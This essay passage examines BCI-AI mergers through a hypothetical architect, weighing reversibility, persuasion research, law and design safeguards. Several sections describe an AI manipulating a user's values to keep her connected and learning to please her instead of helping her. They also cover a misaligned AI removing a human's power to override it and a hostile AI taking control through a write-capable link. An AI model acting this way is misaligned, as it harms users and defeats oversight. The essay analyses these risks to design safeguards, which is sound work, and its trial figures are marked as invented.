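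Marta could avoid this problem by signing an instruction before the operation, when the AI could not yet influence her, such as "Disconnect me after ten years, whatever I say then." Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But she would be signing it without knowing anything about merged life, and if her values really have improved since then, the contract would let her less considerate earlier self overrule her. Zhao and Lin cite Hurst and Bobier, who argue that such contracts should not override a competent user whose experience has changed her mind. Ulysses also knew that his wish to steer towards the Sirens would pass when the song ended, while Marta's concern for residents may last for the rest of her life.

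A better directive would specify kinds of influence instead of a date. In it, Marta could ask to be disconnected if the records showed that the AI had changed her values by means she would have refused beforehand. The directive would not apply if she came to care about residents through open argument and meeting them.

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, suggest that doctors ask patients with deep brain stimulators about their treatment twice, once with the current on and once with it off. If the answers agree, the current did not change the decision. In a fictional example, Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she refuses a difficult operation that might remove the cancer, but with it off, she feels able to face the operation. She is legally competent both times, so a doctor who asked only once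 would not know that her choice depended on the device.

Meier and D'Sa also describe a real patient with Parkinson's disease, whose case Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004. With his stimulator on, his ability to make decisions declined so badly that he had to go into a psychiatric hospital. Doctors had to turn it off to discuss his treatment with him, which brought back his severe symptoms. He chose to have it turned on again, knowing he would lose his competence and spend his life in the hospital. His case shows that a person can choose to keep a device even while it is switched off. It also shows that disconnection is not a neutral state, because his symptoms gave him a powerful reason to turn the device back on.

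Marta would face similar pressure if she could no longer remember the building rules. A more serious difficulty is that the main effects of deep brain stimulation usually disappear within hours, but ten years of learning would not. If Marta still cared about residents after a weekend disconnected, her doctors would know only that the AI wasn't producing the feeling from moment to moment.

| Rule | If the AI improved her values | If the AI manipulated her |
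|---|---|---|
| Follow the current person | She keeps the link, rightly | She keeps the link, wrongly |
| Disconnect on a date she set beforehand | She loses the link, wrongly | She loses the link, rightly |
| Decide while disconnected | She probably keeps it, unless she can no longer see why it was good | She may notice, but only if the influence fades |

The best arrangement is probably a directive that guarantees a long break and lets Marta make the final decision during it. She could then judge the link while disconnected, without her earlier self dictating the result. She would also need evidence from other people, because she could be sincerely wrong about having improved. For example, the residents of her buildings could say whether she had started to listen to them.

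### When the AI can influence the verdict

A user's approval is good evidence for a merger only if users of bad mergers tend to disapprove. Suppose half of all mergers are good for the user, and 90% of the people in good mergers say they want to stay. If the AI is bad at persuasion, perhaps only 30% of the people in bad mergers say so. The chance that a merger is good, given that the user wants to stay, is then

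0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose a more capable AI can persuade 85% of the people in bad mergers to stay:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85) ≈ 51%

Her doctors can now learn almost nothing from her approval, although she is just as sincere as before. These percentages are invented, but AI systems can already persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing.

The best evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers, most of them from the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about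 a non-political topic.

The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, and 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

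The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and people could hardly tell whether the claims were accurate.

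In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

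They tested written conversation between strangers, not neural links, and instructed the AI to persuade. An AI connected to the brain might be more persuasive, because it could respond to Marta's hidden reactions and its claims could feel like her own memories, but nobody knows. A company that charged Marta a monthly fee would have an obvious reason to train the AI to keep her connected, even if the AI might not otherwise try to.

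The fading effect gives some support for a long break before Marta decides. A break of several months might weaken beliefs the AI had recently persuaded her to adopt, though values she had acted on for ten years could last much longer. However long the break is, the AI shouldn't advise her on whether to end it. Richter thinks people can delegate operational and strategic tasks to a device without giving up their moral autonomy. Marta could let the AI choose a route or plan a building schedule, but whether it should keep shaping her values is a moral question she should answer without it.

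### Merging as a safety strategy

Some people hope that nobody will want to disconnect, because they think merging could protect humanity from AI. In his 2017 blog post, Altman argued that humans and machines would conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, so they should become "one team". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) quotes the alternative to merging he described, in which humans are the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

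Strad, a technology worker writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that making an AI part of us would tie its motives to ours more strongly than programming could. This would help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Strad admits that it is unclear what merging means or whether it would give people control.

The pseudonymous writer niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, looked for a clear account of how merging would make AI safe and could not find one. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* therefore considers several things "merging" might mean.

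A person's brain could supply the AI's values. The AI would show her possible outcomes, read how much she wanted each one, and try to bring about the ones she wanted most. But niplav doubts that the brain stores a person's ultimate goals separately from her habits and plans, in a form that an AI could use. Alternatively, the person could do the long-term planning while the AI handled short-term tasks, or she could have the power to override its actions.

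If the AI's goals differed from those of the person merged with it, it would have a reason to remove her power to interfere, because she could use that power to stop the AI from achieving its goals. So merging would help only if the AI was already willing to let her interfere, and such an AI would already have much of the good behaviour that the merger was supposed to produce.

niplav thinks most proposals for merging really amount to faster communication. A person with a keyboard can already give an AI feedback and inspect its work. If a BCI made her twice as fast at supervising an AI, she would lose that advantage as soon as the AI became twice as capable. A link that could write to her brain might also let a hostile AI take control of her. A read-only link would remove this particular danger, though the AI could still learn more about how to manipulate her.

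The argument assumes that advanced AI systems will pursue their goals as far as they can. A system that didn't might leave a person's override alone, and then faster supervision could be useful. niplav became somewhat more optimistic about BCIs while writing the essay, but still expected more from other research, such as work on understanding what happens inside neural networks.

The objection to Strad's suggestion doesn't depend on that assumption. Tying two sets of motives together doesn't determine which will change. When the AI taught Marta to like one supplier's staircases, their preferences became more alike because hers changed. A merger could bring people and AI into perfect agreement this way without making the AI any safer.

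### The cost of leaving alone

Marta might conclude that the link was bad for her and still be unable to leave without falling far behind her rivals. In the earlier example, she scored 100 before the merger, 140 with the AI and 88 after disconnection. Suppose her rivals also scored 100 when she joined, so the link put her 40 points ahead. Ten years later they have all joined and score 140. The link no longer gives her an advantage, but leaving would put her 52 points behind.

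If all the architects disconnected together and lost the same amount, none would fall behind the others. But each would lose work by going first, so they could all regret the merger and still stay in it without anyone forcing them. Firms and countries could get stuck in the same way, particularly if they thought their rivals would use a pause to overtake them. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a similar attitude to technological scale in general, in which people assume they must join it because they cannot beat it.

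This pressure might not keep people merged forever. niplav points out that once an AI is better than humans at most of a task, the human slows the team down, and a company that uses only AI may do better. Marta's employer, who once insisted she stay connected, could then decide that the AI works better without her. Clients might still prefer a human architect, or the law might require one to sign the drawings. But merging would keep people economically relevant only while they added something the AI could not do more cheaply alone.

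### Suppliers and states

A company can also end a user's merger with its device by going out of business. Second Sight, an American company, sold a retinal implant called Argus II that gave blind people a crude form of artificial vision. More than 350 people around the world had received its implants by the time it ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting them, according to a 2022 investigation by IEEE Spectrum. A user whose implant failed might be unable to get it repaired, and would then have to choose between leaving it in her eye and having another operation to remove it.

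The makers of the Australian epilepsy implant also ran out of money, but in that case surgeons removed the devices. The two cases show that when a supplier goes bankrupt, people can be left with an implant they can no longer use or lose one they want to keep.

Zhao and Lin point out that a patient who keeps an implant may need new batteries, recalibration and software updates, and that somebody has to pay for them. They cite a study by Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues, who interviewed 23 researchers and 21 patients involved in trials of neural implants and found no clear standard for whether patients should keep the devices afterwards. They also draw on Goering and colleagues' idea of "moral entanglement", which holds that a research team acquires duties to a patient beyond the original trial when it trains her to rely on a device and watches it become central to her life. These duties don't have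 to include maintaining the device for ever, but the team should at least plan for when its funding ends.

Marta would depend on her supplier even more, because the AI runs on the company's computers. The company could disconnect her without surgery by closing her account, or raise the price once she could no longer work without the AI. A government could order the company to do either, or to change what the AI tells its users.

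Governments can also influence the decision less directly. The Chinese province of Hubei has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI. Zhao and Lin worry that hospitals may come to treat removal as the normal outcome because there is no similar arrangement for keeping the device. This is plausible, though they don't show that the price has changed anyone's decision. With a commercial product like Marta's, the pressure would probably be to keep the device, since the company would earn money only from users who stayed.

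### Removal in law

Existing rules give people more control over their brain data than over whether they keep an implant. The broadest international text is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted and which took effect on 12 November 2025 (Smedley, 2025). It covers neurotechnology from design to disposal but is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, UNESCO wants governments to prevent misuse by businesses and employers, and warns about products that encourage dependency. These concerns fit Marta's situation, but she couldn't use the Recommendation to make a company disconnect her or keep her connected.

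The Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles for medical research, allows volunteers to withdraw from a study at any time. Zhao and Lin object to the usual assumption that withdrawing means having the implant removed. None of the three sets of Chinese guidelines they examined explains what to do if a user no longer wants the removal she agreed to.

Privacy law is more developed. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that makes brain-reading headsets, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws protect. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't name neural data among its special categories, although Zhao and Lin say it treats neural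 data as one. A brain recording gets this protection only if it also belongs to a listed category, such as health data or some biometric data.

| Instrument | What it covers | What it provides on removal |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Ethics of neurotechnology, from design to disposal | Zhao and Lin quote a call for continued care after research; no enforceable right to keep or remove a device |
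| Declaration of Helsinki | Medical research | A right to leave the study; no specific rule for implants |
| Chinese BCI guidelines, 2024–2026 | Consent, risk, data and ethical review | A right to withdraw; no procedure if the user changes her mind about removal |
| GDPR | Personal data | Rights to withdraw consent and, in many cases, have data erased; nothing on the device |
| Colorado and California privacy laws | Neural data about consumers | Rights over the data, including deletion; nothing on the device |
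| Chile's constitution | Brain activity and information from it | No specific rule on removing implants |

The data laws are also better suited to reading from the brain than to writing to it. California, for instance, defines neural data as information that comes from measuring a person's nervous system. That definition would cover a recording of Marta thinking about a staircase, but would be less likely to cover the signal the AI sent back to make her prefer a particular supplier.

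Marta's strongest legal protection may be the ordinary rule that surgeons cannot operate on a competent adult without her consent. It would usually stop anyone from removing her implant while she objected, even if she had signed a Ulysses contract. But it would not stop the company from switching off the AI remotely, or oblige any surgeon to remove the implant if she wanted to disconnect.

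## Design conditions for a reversible merger

A right to disconnect would do little for Marta if surgeons could not remove her implant safely, or if she could no longer work without the AI. Designers settle much of this before the operation. Eight conditions would give her the best chance of returning towards baseline. Some come from published proposals, mostly for medical implants, and the others are inferences from what happened to patients, monkeys and doctors who used simpler technology.

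### Add to working functions without replacing them

If an implant takes over a healthy brain function, the person may have nothing to fall back on when the implant stops working. For the surgery, Turner and Schneider advise using implants to supplement intact tissue. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests, though it cannot prove, that the person also has to keep using the function.

Designers could program the AI to wait ten seconds before supplying an answer when the implant detects that Marta is trying to remember a rule. For one question in five, chosen at random, it could supply nothing unless she asked. Those questions would give her practice and show researchers how well she was remembering by herself. Every few months she would take a longer test with the AI off.

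An architect who looks up sixty rules a day and waits ten seconds for each loses ten minutes. She can spare that time, but a surgeon in an emergency could not.

This condition applies only to functions that still work. If a stroke has already destroyed part of Marta's visual cortex, a circuit that replaces the lost function doesn't put healthy tissue out of use. Switching it off would return her to her baseline of partial blindness.

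### Separate reading from writing, and limit the writing

Someone who can change an implant's settings may be able to change what it does to the brain. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) recommends one login for viewing a device's data and another for changing its settings. The patient could reset or block either. The proposal is meant to keep out hackers and covers access to the device, not the stimulation. Marta's designers could extend it by putting the recorder and the stimulator on separate chips, so she could cut power to the stimulator while the recorder kept running.

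*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's computing website, proposes a form of adaptive deep brain stimulation that would let software adjust the voltage, frequency and pulse width within a range approved beforehand. Any departure would trigger a clinical review. The essay, which defends medically supervised devices rather than enhancement, also proposes that commercial devices read only from brain areas that control movement unless the patient agrees to more. Marta's implant could not work under that default because memory involves other areas.

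Even the Neurochip's weak pulses changed the monkeys' neural pathways when repeated for days. Marta's designers should therefore limit how many pulses each site receives in a day, as well as limiting each pulse. Engineers could check both limits by instructing the AI to exceed them and measuring the current at the electrodes.

Electrical limits also don't control content. The pulses that made Marta prefer one supplier's staircases might be no stronger than those that gave her a correct stair width. A separate program could inspect the text the AI had retrieved before the implant turned it into stimulation, and block anything outside the building codes she had approved. The AI could still choose which rules to bring to her attention.

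The main drawback of strict limits is that they rule out the tightest links. A circuit that exchanged signals with Marta's cortex every few milliseconds would soon reach any low daily limit.

### Make AI-originated content recognisable

If Marta can't tell which memories came from the AI, she can't question them when they arrive or find them later. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) points out that people who type or click can see at once whether their input was correct, while users of brain-computer interfaces have little ability to check or retract what an AI does with their neural data.

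The implant could add a marker to each AI-supplied memory, such as a faint tingling in the left thumb. A chip outside the AI's control would produce the tingling, so the AI couldn't omit it. A log outside Marta's head would record what the AI sent and where it found it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends keeping records of users' interventions and their effects, and showing users at every stage how they and the system share control. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 177 studies on BCIs in elderly care in *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust*, and want the interface to disclose uncertainty as well. The implant could signal the AI's uncertainty with a double tingle.

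No one has tested a marker like this. Researchers could give Marta fifty rules through the implant and fifty in a book, then ask her which came from which source. They should ask again a year later, because people often remember a fact after they have forgotten where they learned it. Whenever she uses a stair width in a drawing, she also forms an unmarked memory of using it.

Markers would also take up attention. For someone like Patient 3, whose warning unit was "always beeping", they could be a constant reminder of the device.

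### Cognitive co-regulation

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that constraining AI from outside cannot make it safe, because it already takes part in people's attention and reasoning. They propose that designers instead treat the person and the AI as one cognitive system in which each limits the other, an approach they call cognitive co-regulation. The person sets goals and makes value judgements, while the AI searches large amounts of information and explores alternatives.

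Gutoreva and colleagues think such systems should show where information came from when possible, communicate uncertainty, let people compare sources, and prompt them to check when the stakes are high. They also want explicit boundaries on what people delegate. Marta's implant might show her a stair width and the code it came from, flag that a newer edition has a different figure, and prompt her to check before she signs the drawings.

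Gutoreva and colleagues make the more controversial claim that AI acts before conscious deliberation, at a level that conventional oversight cannot reach. They call this "System 0", a term from Chiriatti and colleagues. It comes before the fast, intuitive System 1 and the slow, deliberate System 2 of a well-known psychological theory. For example, a news feed selects what a reader will see before she thinks about any of it. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that System 0 is a theoretical proposal and still needs direct testing.

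The claim is plausible if it is about the order in which information reaches a person. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), by one of the researchers who proposed System 0, places it in search engines, recommendation systems and language models, outside the individual brain. But newspaper editors have always chosen stories before their readers could think about them. A claim that AI directly controls the unconscious brain processes that precede deliberation would need much more evidence than the existence of news feeds.

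Marta's implant would act on her brain directly, so she could not look away from its output as she could from a page. Her own oversight would fail, but an auditor could still check the implant by reading the log, repeating the AI's search and finding out what it had left out.

Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. But if Marta agrees with the AI, that could be because it is right or because she has stopped thinking. They also discuss a better distinction, between how often people rely on an AI and whether they rely on it when they should. Suppose the AI is right about 80 rules out of 100 and Marta accepts 80 of its answers. If she chooses which to accept at random, she will on average accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones. Researchers could detect such indiscriminate acceptance by planting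 harmless errors in the AI's answers and seeing whether she catches them.

Co-regulation is a useful description of a good partnership, but it can't replace control from outside. If Marta can't refuse what the AI gives her, she isn't regulating it at all.

### Provide a disconnect outside the AI and a safe way to fail

If Marta had to disconnect by thinking "disconnect", the AI would have to decide what she meant. It might mistake a thought about disconnecting a drain for a command, or answer a real command with a persuasive reason to stay connected.

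The safest disconnect would be a physical switch that cuts power to the stimulator, such as a magnet held over the implant for five seconds. Schroder and colleagues propose letting patients turn off a device's wireless connection, perhaps through a phone. That would help against hackers, but the company could change the app. Engineers could test the switch by running software designed to keep the link open and checking that the current still falls to zero at every electrode. They should also check that Marta can use it when she is exhausted or frightened.

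*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) assumes that the user's own brain must do any processing that directly determines whether her consent is valid. Taken literally, this rule is too strict, since people can give valid consent after reading notes or asking a lawyer, but it is sensible for the last step in deciding whether to keep an AI. After Marta used the switch, the link could stay off for at least a day so that she would decide without its help whether to reconnect.

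Richter thinks delegation becomes a problem when a system changes a patient's goals in ways she can't understand, assess, challenge or interrupt. A switch only gives her the ability to interrupt. An angry partner could also use it against Marta's will, or she could trigger it by accident.

Faults can also end a link without warning. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives recommendations for devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. FDA Law Blog's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* reports that an earlier draft gave blood pressure and depth of anaesthesia as examples and listed fallback modes as a possible safety feature. The consultancy RegDesk defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating.

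In Marta's case, the stimulator could stop and a tone could warn her that she was working without the AI. Whether this is safe depends on what she can still do. If the AI fails while she is directing the removal of a load-bearing wall, she has to know enough to halt the work. Engineers should test this with surprise failures during simulated jobs, for instance by cutting the network or draining the battery. If she cannot cope, she shouldn't do that job with the link on either. She could then lose some of the work she wanted the implant for.

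Software updates need a fallback too. Schroder and colleagues recommend that implants automatically return to a stable version when an update fails, because a disabled implant may need surgery. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes keeping every version of the AI model so that doctors can go back to one that worked. But restoring an old model does not undo changes in the brain, so if Marta has adapted to the new version, the old one may no longer suit her.

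### Limit co-adaptation

An AI that keeps adjusting to Marta may learn to please her instead of helping her. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls this kind of failure "neuroadaptive overfitting". An adaptive system gets better at some short-term measure, such as how quickly the user accepts its suggestions, while a goal that matters more to her suffers:

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

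where ΔP is the change in short-term performance and ΔG is the change in the lasting goal. The system's way of helping must have changed through repeated use. An AI that was too eager from the start would be giving too much assistance, which Nagarajan treats as a different problem.

Suppose Marta's AI makes 100 design suggestions a month. In January she accepts 70, and when researchers ask her the next day, she says 67 of them expressed what she wanted. By December the AI has learned what she accepts when she is tired. She now accepts 90, but says only 72 expressed what she wanted. The company can report that she accepts 20 more suggestions a month, but the number she later disowns has risen from 3 to 18, and the share that expressed what she wanted has fallen from about 96% to 80%.

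Marta also stands by five more suggestions a month than before, so someone could call this an improvement. Nagarajan therefore wants researchers to choose the lasting goal before they see the results. If Marta cares most about keeping unwanted ideas out of her buildings, the AI has overfitted.

Nagarajan's remedy is to vary how much the AI does. In outline,

mode = π(E, U, S, F, G)

where π is the rule for choosing the mode, E is the evidence from the decoder, U is the uncertainty, S is what is at stake, F is the user's fatigue or effort, and G is her goals. When the evidence is strong and little is at stake, the AI acts fast. When it is less certain, it offers alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation. When the uncertainty or the stakes are high, it asks for explicit confirmation, does nothing or returns control to her.

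To test such a rule, researchers could feed the same decoded brain signals to versions of the AI that differed only in how much they assisted. Any difference in Marta's sense of authorship would then come from the assistance rather than the decoding. Nagarajan presents this as a proposal to test and reports no new experiments.

The rule requires estimates of the uncertainty and the stakes. If the AI makes them, it may estimate the least uncertainty when its model of her is least accurate. Designers could have a separate program make the estimates, and let the AI adapt only in scheduled updates that they could inspect and reverse. They could also avoid training it on how readily she accepts its suggestions. Her brain would still adapt to the AI, but the AI would be more stable.

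The drawbacks are more calibration, slower help and more questions for the user. Richter considers a woman with a stimulator that treats her depression but might wrongly classify ordinary grief at a funeral as a symptom. Asking her before each stimulation would help, but he notes that this seems impractical if she has to answer several times a day.

### Keep the hardware removable and the records portable

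Surgeons may be unable to take out an implant without injuring the brain, or the company that made it may go bankrupt and leave nobody who knows how to run it. The evidence on implants suggests using electrodes on the surface of the brain where they record enough detail, as few penetrating threads as possible, and no added genes that doctors can't remove, although these choices produce a less detailed signal. Surgeons should also practise removing implants from animals that have had them for years, because a device that comes out easily after a month may not after ten years.

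Marta would also need the recordings and test scores from before her operation, every version of the decoder, and the log of what the AI sent. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes data trusts, in which an independent body holds neural recordings on patients' behalf. A trust like that could keep Marta's records if her supplier failed. Another company could check whether the records were complete by trying to run her implant from them.

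Such records would be a serious risk to her privacy. Schroder and colleagues discuss a 2020 survey of seven existing BCI systems, none of which encrypted its data. They recommend encrypting whatever leaves the brain, and the trust would also have to encrypt what it stored.

### Schedule periods of disconnection

Marta may not notice what she is losing while the AI makes up for it. Nagarajan suggests withdrawing the AI's support under controlled conditions and measuring what users can still do. This could show when more assistance improved users' task performance but left what mattered to them no better, or made it worse.

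Marta could spend one weekend a month and four weeks a year disconnected. The weekends would show whether she could cope with losing the connection suddenly. The longer breaks would give her skills time to recover and let researchers compare her with her baseline and with similar architects without implants. The researchers would need to take several baseline measurements before she gets the implant, because they can't take any more afterwards.

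Breaks would cost the user income and might cause distress, as the removal of the seizure-warning implant did for Rita Leggett. If an implant prevents seizures, doctors should supervise a reduction in its help instead of switching it off for a month.

The table separates what published work proposes from what the evidence suggests.

| Condition | Published proposal | Inferred from evidence |
|---|---|---|
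| Add without replacing | Supplement intact tissue (Turner and Schneider) | Keep the person practising |
| Limit writing | Separate logins (Schroder and colleagues); approved stimulation range (*Superintelligence, Superintimate*) | Daily limits at each site; checks on content |
| Recognisable content | Show sources and uncertainty (Gutoreva and colleagues) | A marker that the person can feel |
| Independent disconnect | User control of connections (Schroder and colleagues) | A physical switch; a delay before reconnecting |
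| Safe failure | Fallback modes (FDA) | Test what the person can do alone |
| Limited co-adaptation | Assistance that varies with uncertainty and stakes (Nagarajan) | No training on acceptance |
| Removable hardware, portable records | Version histories and data trusts (*Superintelligence, Superintimate*) | Fewer threads; no permanent genes |
| Scheduled disconnection | Controlled withdrawal of AI support (Nagarajan) | Long breaks and a comparison group |

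### A memory implant in four levels

Suppose Marta's doctors introduce her memory implant gradually. At level 1 it only reads her brain, and answers appear on a screen. At level 2 it writes marked answers into her memory when she asks for them. At level 3 marked answers arrive without a request, ten seconds after she starts trying to remember. At level 4 answers arrive immediately, without a request or markers.

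She spends two weeks at each level, then two months, then six months, with a four-week break after each period. The periods start short because a test can only find a loss that has already happened. If losses build up steadily, the short periods should let the tests catch them while they are small. Short periods would not protect her from a loss that appeared suddenly after five months.

Before the operation, Marta's average score on a test of building rules is 100. Her doctors estimate what the link has cost her by comparing her with architects who also averaged 100 and have no implant:

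loss = comparison group's score − Marta's unaided score

Her score varies from one sitting to the next, with a standard deviation of 3 points. She takes the test four times before the operation and four times at the end of each break. If the sittings are independent and the comparison group is large, the margin of error for the loss is

1.96 × √(3²/4 + 3²/4) ≈ 4 points

Marta decides beforehand that she will not risk losing more than 8 points. She may therefore continue only if

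loss + 4 < 8

She can continue only if her doctors have good evidence that the loss is below 8. If they had to prove a loss above 8 before stopping, she could continue with an estimated loss of 11, because the true loss might still be 7.

She must also correctly identify at least 90 of 100 memories as her own or the AI's. She would get about 50 right by guessing. If the disconnect fails once, the trial stops immediately.

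These invented results come from the last break at each level:

| Level | Time since last break | Score with AI | Unaided, first day | Unaided, end of break | Comparison group | Loss | Memories identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. On a screen | 6 months | 112 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| 2. Marked, on request | 6 months | 120 | 96 | 100 | 101 | 1 | 96 |
| 3. Marked, automatic | 6 months | 132 | 88 | 99 | 102 | 3 | 91 |
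| 4. Unmarked, immediate | 2 months | 140 | 80 | 92 | 103 | 11 | 58 |

Marta passes the first three levels. At level 3, her score is much lower on the first day of the break, but it recovers. She fails both tests after two months at level 4, so her doctors switch off the writing and do not start the six-month period.

Three months later her unaided score is 100 and the comparison group is still at 103. Her loss is 3, so she passes that test again, and her ability to recall rules has largely recovered. But she can identify the source of only 60 of the 100 memories, because a break can't add markers that were never there. She has to check the log to know which of the other facts the AI sent. Her doctors let her return to level 3 and close level 4 to her for good.

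The rule excludes her higher score with the AI because otherwise a large enough gain could make up for any loss, and implants that raised scores more would be allowed to do more damage. The tests don't measure values, so before the operation her doctors should also record which staircases she prefers, then ask her to choose again during each break, with the suppliers' names hidden.

### Does integration conflict with reversibility?

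Level 4 comes closest to the seamless link in the original example of Marta remembering a stair width, and it is the level she has to give up. This suggests a general conflict. The AI seems to extend her mind only if she trusts it automatically, uses it without noticing it, and depends on it, but to leave safely she needs to notice what it supplies and be able to do without it.

*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (2025) calls for users to have both trust in the AI agent and a strong sense of control. People can trust someone and stay in control, as when a patient trusts her doctor but still asks for a second opinion. They usually do this by keeping the other person's advice separate from their own thoughts, and a merger would remove that separation.

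Dependence is the easiest part of the conflict to resolve. On Clark and Chalmers's account, Otto has to use his notebook regularly, but he doesn't have to be helpless without it. Someone who usually types can still write by hand. Similarly, Marta could use the AI every day and keep enough skill to manage without it. This takes deliberate practice because support "can slide into substitution", as *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* warns.

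Labels are harder to combine with trust. A label needn't make Marta check every answer, since she could recognise the AI's contributions as easily as a friend's voice and usually accept them without thinking. But a label she no longer notices won't protect her from a wrong answer, and one that always makes her check will stop her from treating the AI as part of her own thinking. The best compromise is probably a faint label for routine answers and a strong one when the AI is uncertain or the stakes are high, though the link would then be seamless only when little depended on it.

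The conflict is most severe for extended consciousness. A circuit that helped produce Marta's visual experience could not label every signal, because she would experience only the finished image. Its rapid exchange with her brain would also be the kind most likely to change her brain. Even so, she might regain her ordinary vision after disconnection if the circuit worked alongside healthy cortex and she kept using that cortex without the circuit. Nobody knows whether both conditions can be met with a link that tight.

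Marta might avoid the problem with a partial merger, in which the AI supplies facts but not values, or she uses it at work and disconnects at home. In the invented trial, level 3 gives her 32 of the 40 points she would have gained at level 4, and she keeps the markers and most of her unaided skill. That is an excellent result for someone who wants to be a better architect, but it would disappoint anyone hoping to become a single mind with the AI.

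Even a partial merger would not keep the AI's influence within fixed limits. An AI that supplied only true facts could still change Marta's values by choosing which facts came to mind. If she remembered every complaint about narrow staircases and none about the cost of wide ones, she would soon prefer wide ones. If IIT's exclusion postulate is true, her consciousness could not be partly merged, because either her brain or the whole joined system would be conscious, but not both. A partial merger would therefore reduce the conflict but not remove it.

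### What would make a merger good?

Reversibility is not enough to make a merger good, because a person can return safely from something that was bad for her. In *Toward a humanized technology*, Wang, Li and Liu (2026) offer a wider standard based on the work of the psychologist Erich Fromm. They want technology to support relationships, autonomy and critical reason rather than fear, dependency and domination. They write mainly about war and peace but also discuss BCIs.

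According to Wang and colleagues, Fromm thought people were torn between freedom and the security of belonging to something larger. A merger could appeal strongly to the wish for security. Someone who never had to make a hard decision alone might feel safer but be less free.

Autonomy is a good criterion because a person who can still question and refuse the AI can correct many of its other mistakes. But it isn't enough. Marta could freely choose a merger that made her lonely, and keep choosing it knowing all the facts.

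Marta's friends can help judge her relationships, but they can be fooled. If the AI prompts every kind remark she makes, they may be fond of a person who hardly thinks about them. But if it reminds her of a friend's birthday and she is glad to call him, the reminder doesn't make the friendship less real.

Competence is the easiest criterion to measure, so companies would probably advertise it. A higher score could save lives if it meant Marta's buildings were safer, but it would be worth much less to her if she no longer enjoyed designing them or felt she had no part in the work.

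The quality of Marta's experience matters too, since even a brilliant career would be no good to her if she felt nothing. But her reports of happiness are hard to rely on, because a device that can write to the brain might produce contentment directly. She could feel that her life was going well while her friendships and work deteriorated.

These criteria can conflict, and no formula can settle every case. The most worrying merger would improve competence and reported happiness, which a company can measure cheaply, while weakening autonomy and relationships.

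Suppose Marta spends ten years linked to an AI that keeps her calm, busy and uninterested in other people. When she disconnects, the surgeon removes the implant without injury, and her skills, brain activity and values all return to baseline. The merger passes every test of reversibility. But her mother died during those years, and Marta hardly visited her. She now cares about this as much as she would have before the merger, and she can't get that time back by disconnecting.

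An irreversible change can also be very good. People who have learned to read cannot look at a street sign in their own language and see only shapes. Learning to read permanently changed how they see and think, and hardly any of them would want to undo it. Similarly, a man whose memory was failing might reasonably accept an implant that surgeons could never remove if it let him go on recognising his children, especially as his memory without it would be getting worse every year.

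A child's parents can see what reading has done for billions of other people, but the first healthy people to merge with an AI would have nobody's experience to go by. They would therefore have the strongest reason to insist that the merger be reversible. If their lives went well for long enough, later users might reasonably decide that they didn't need that option.
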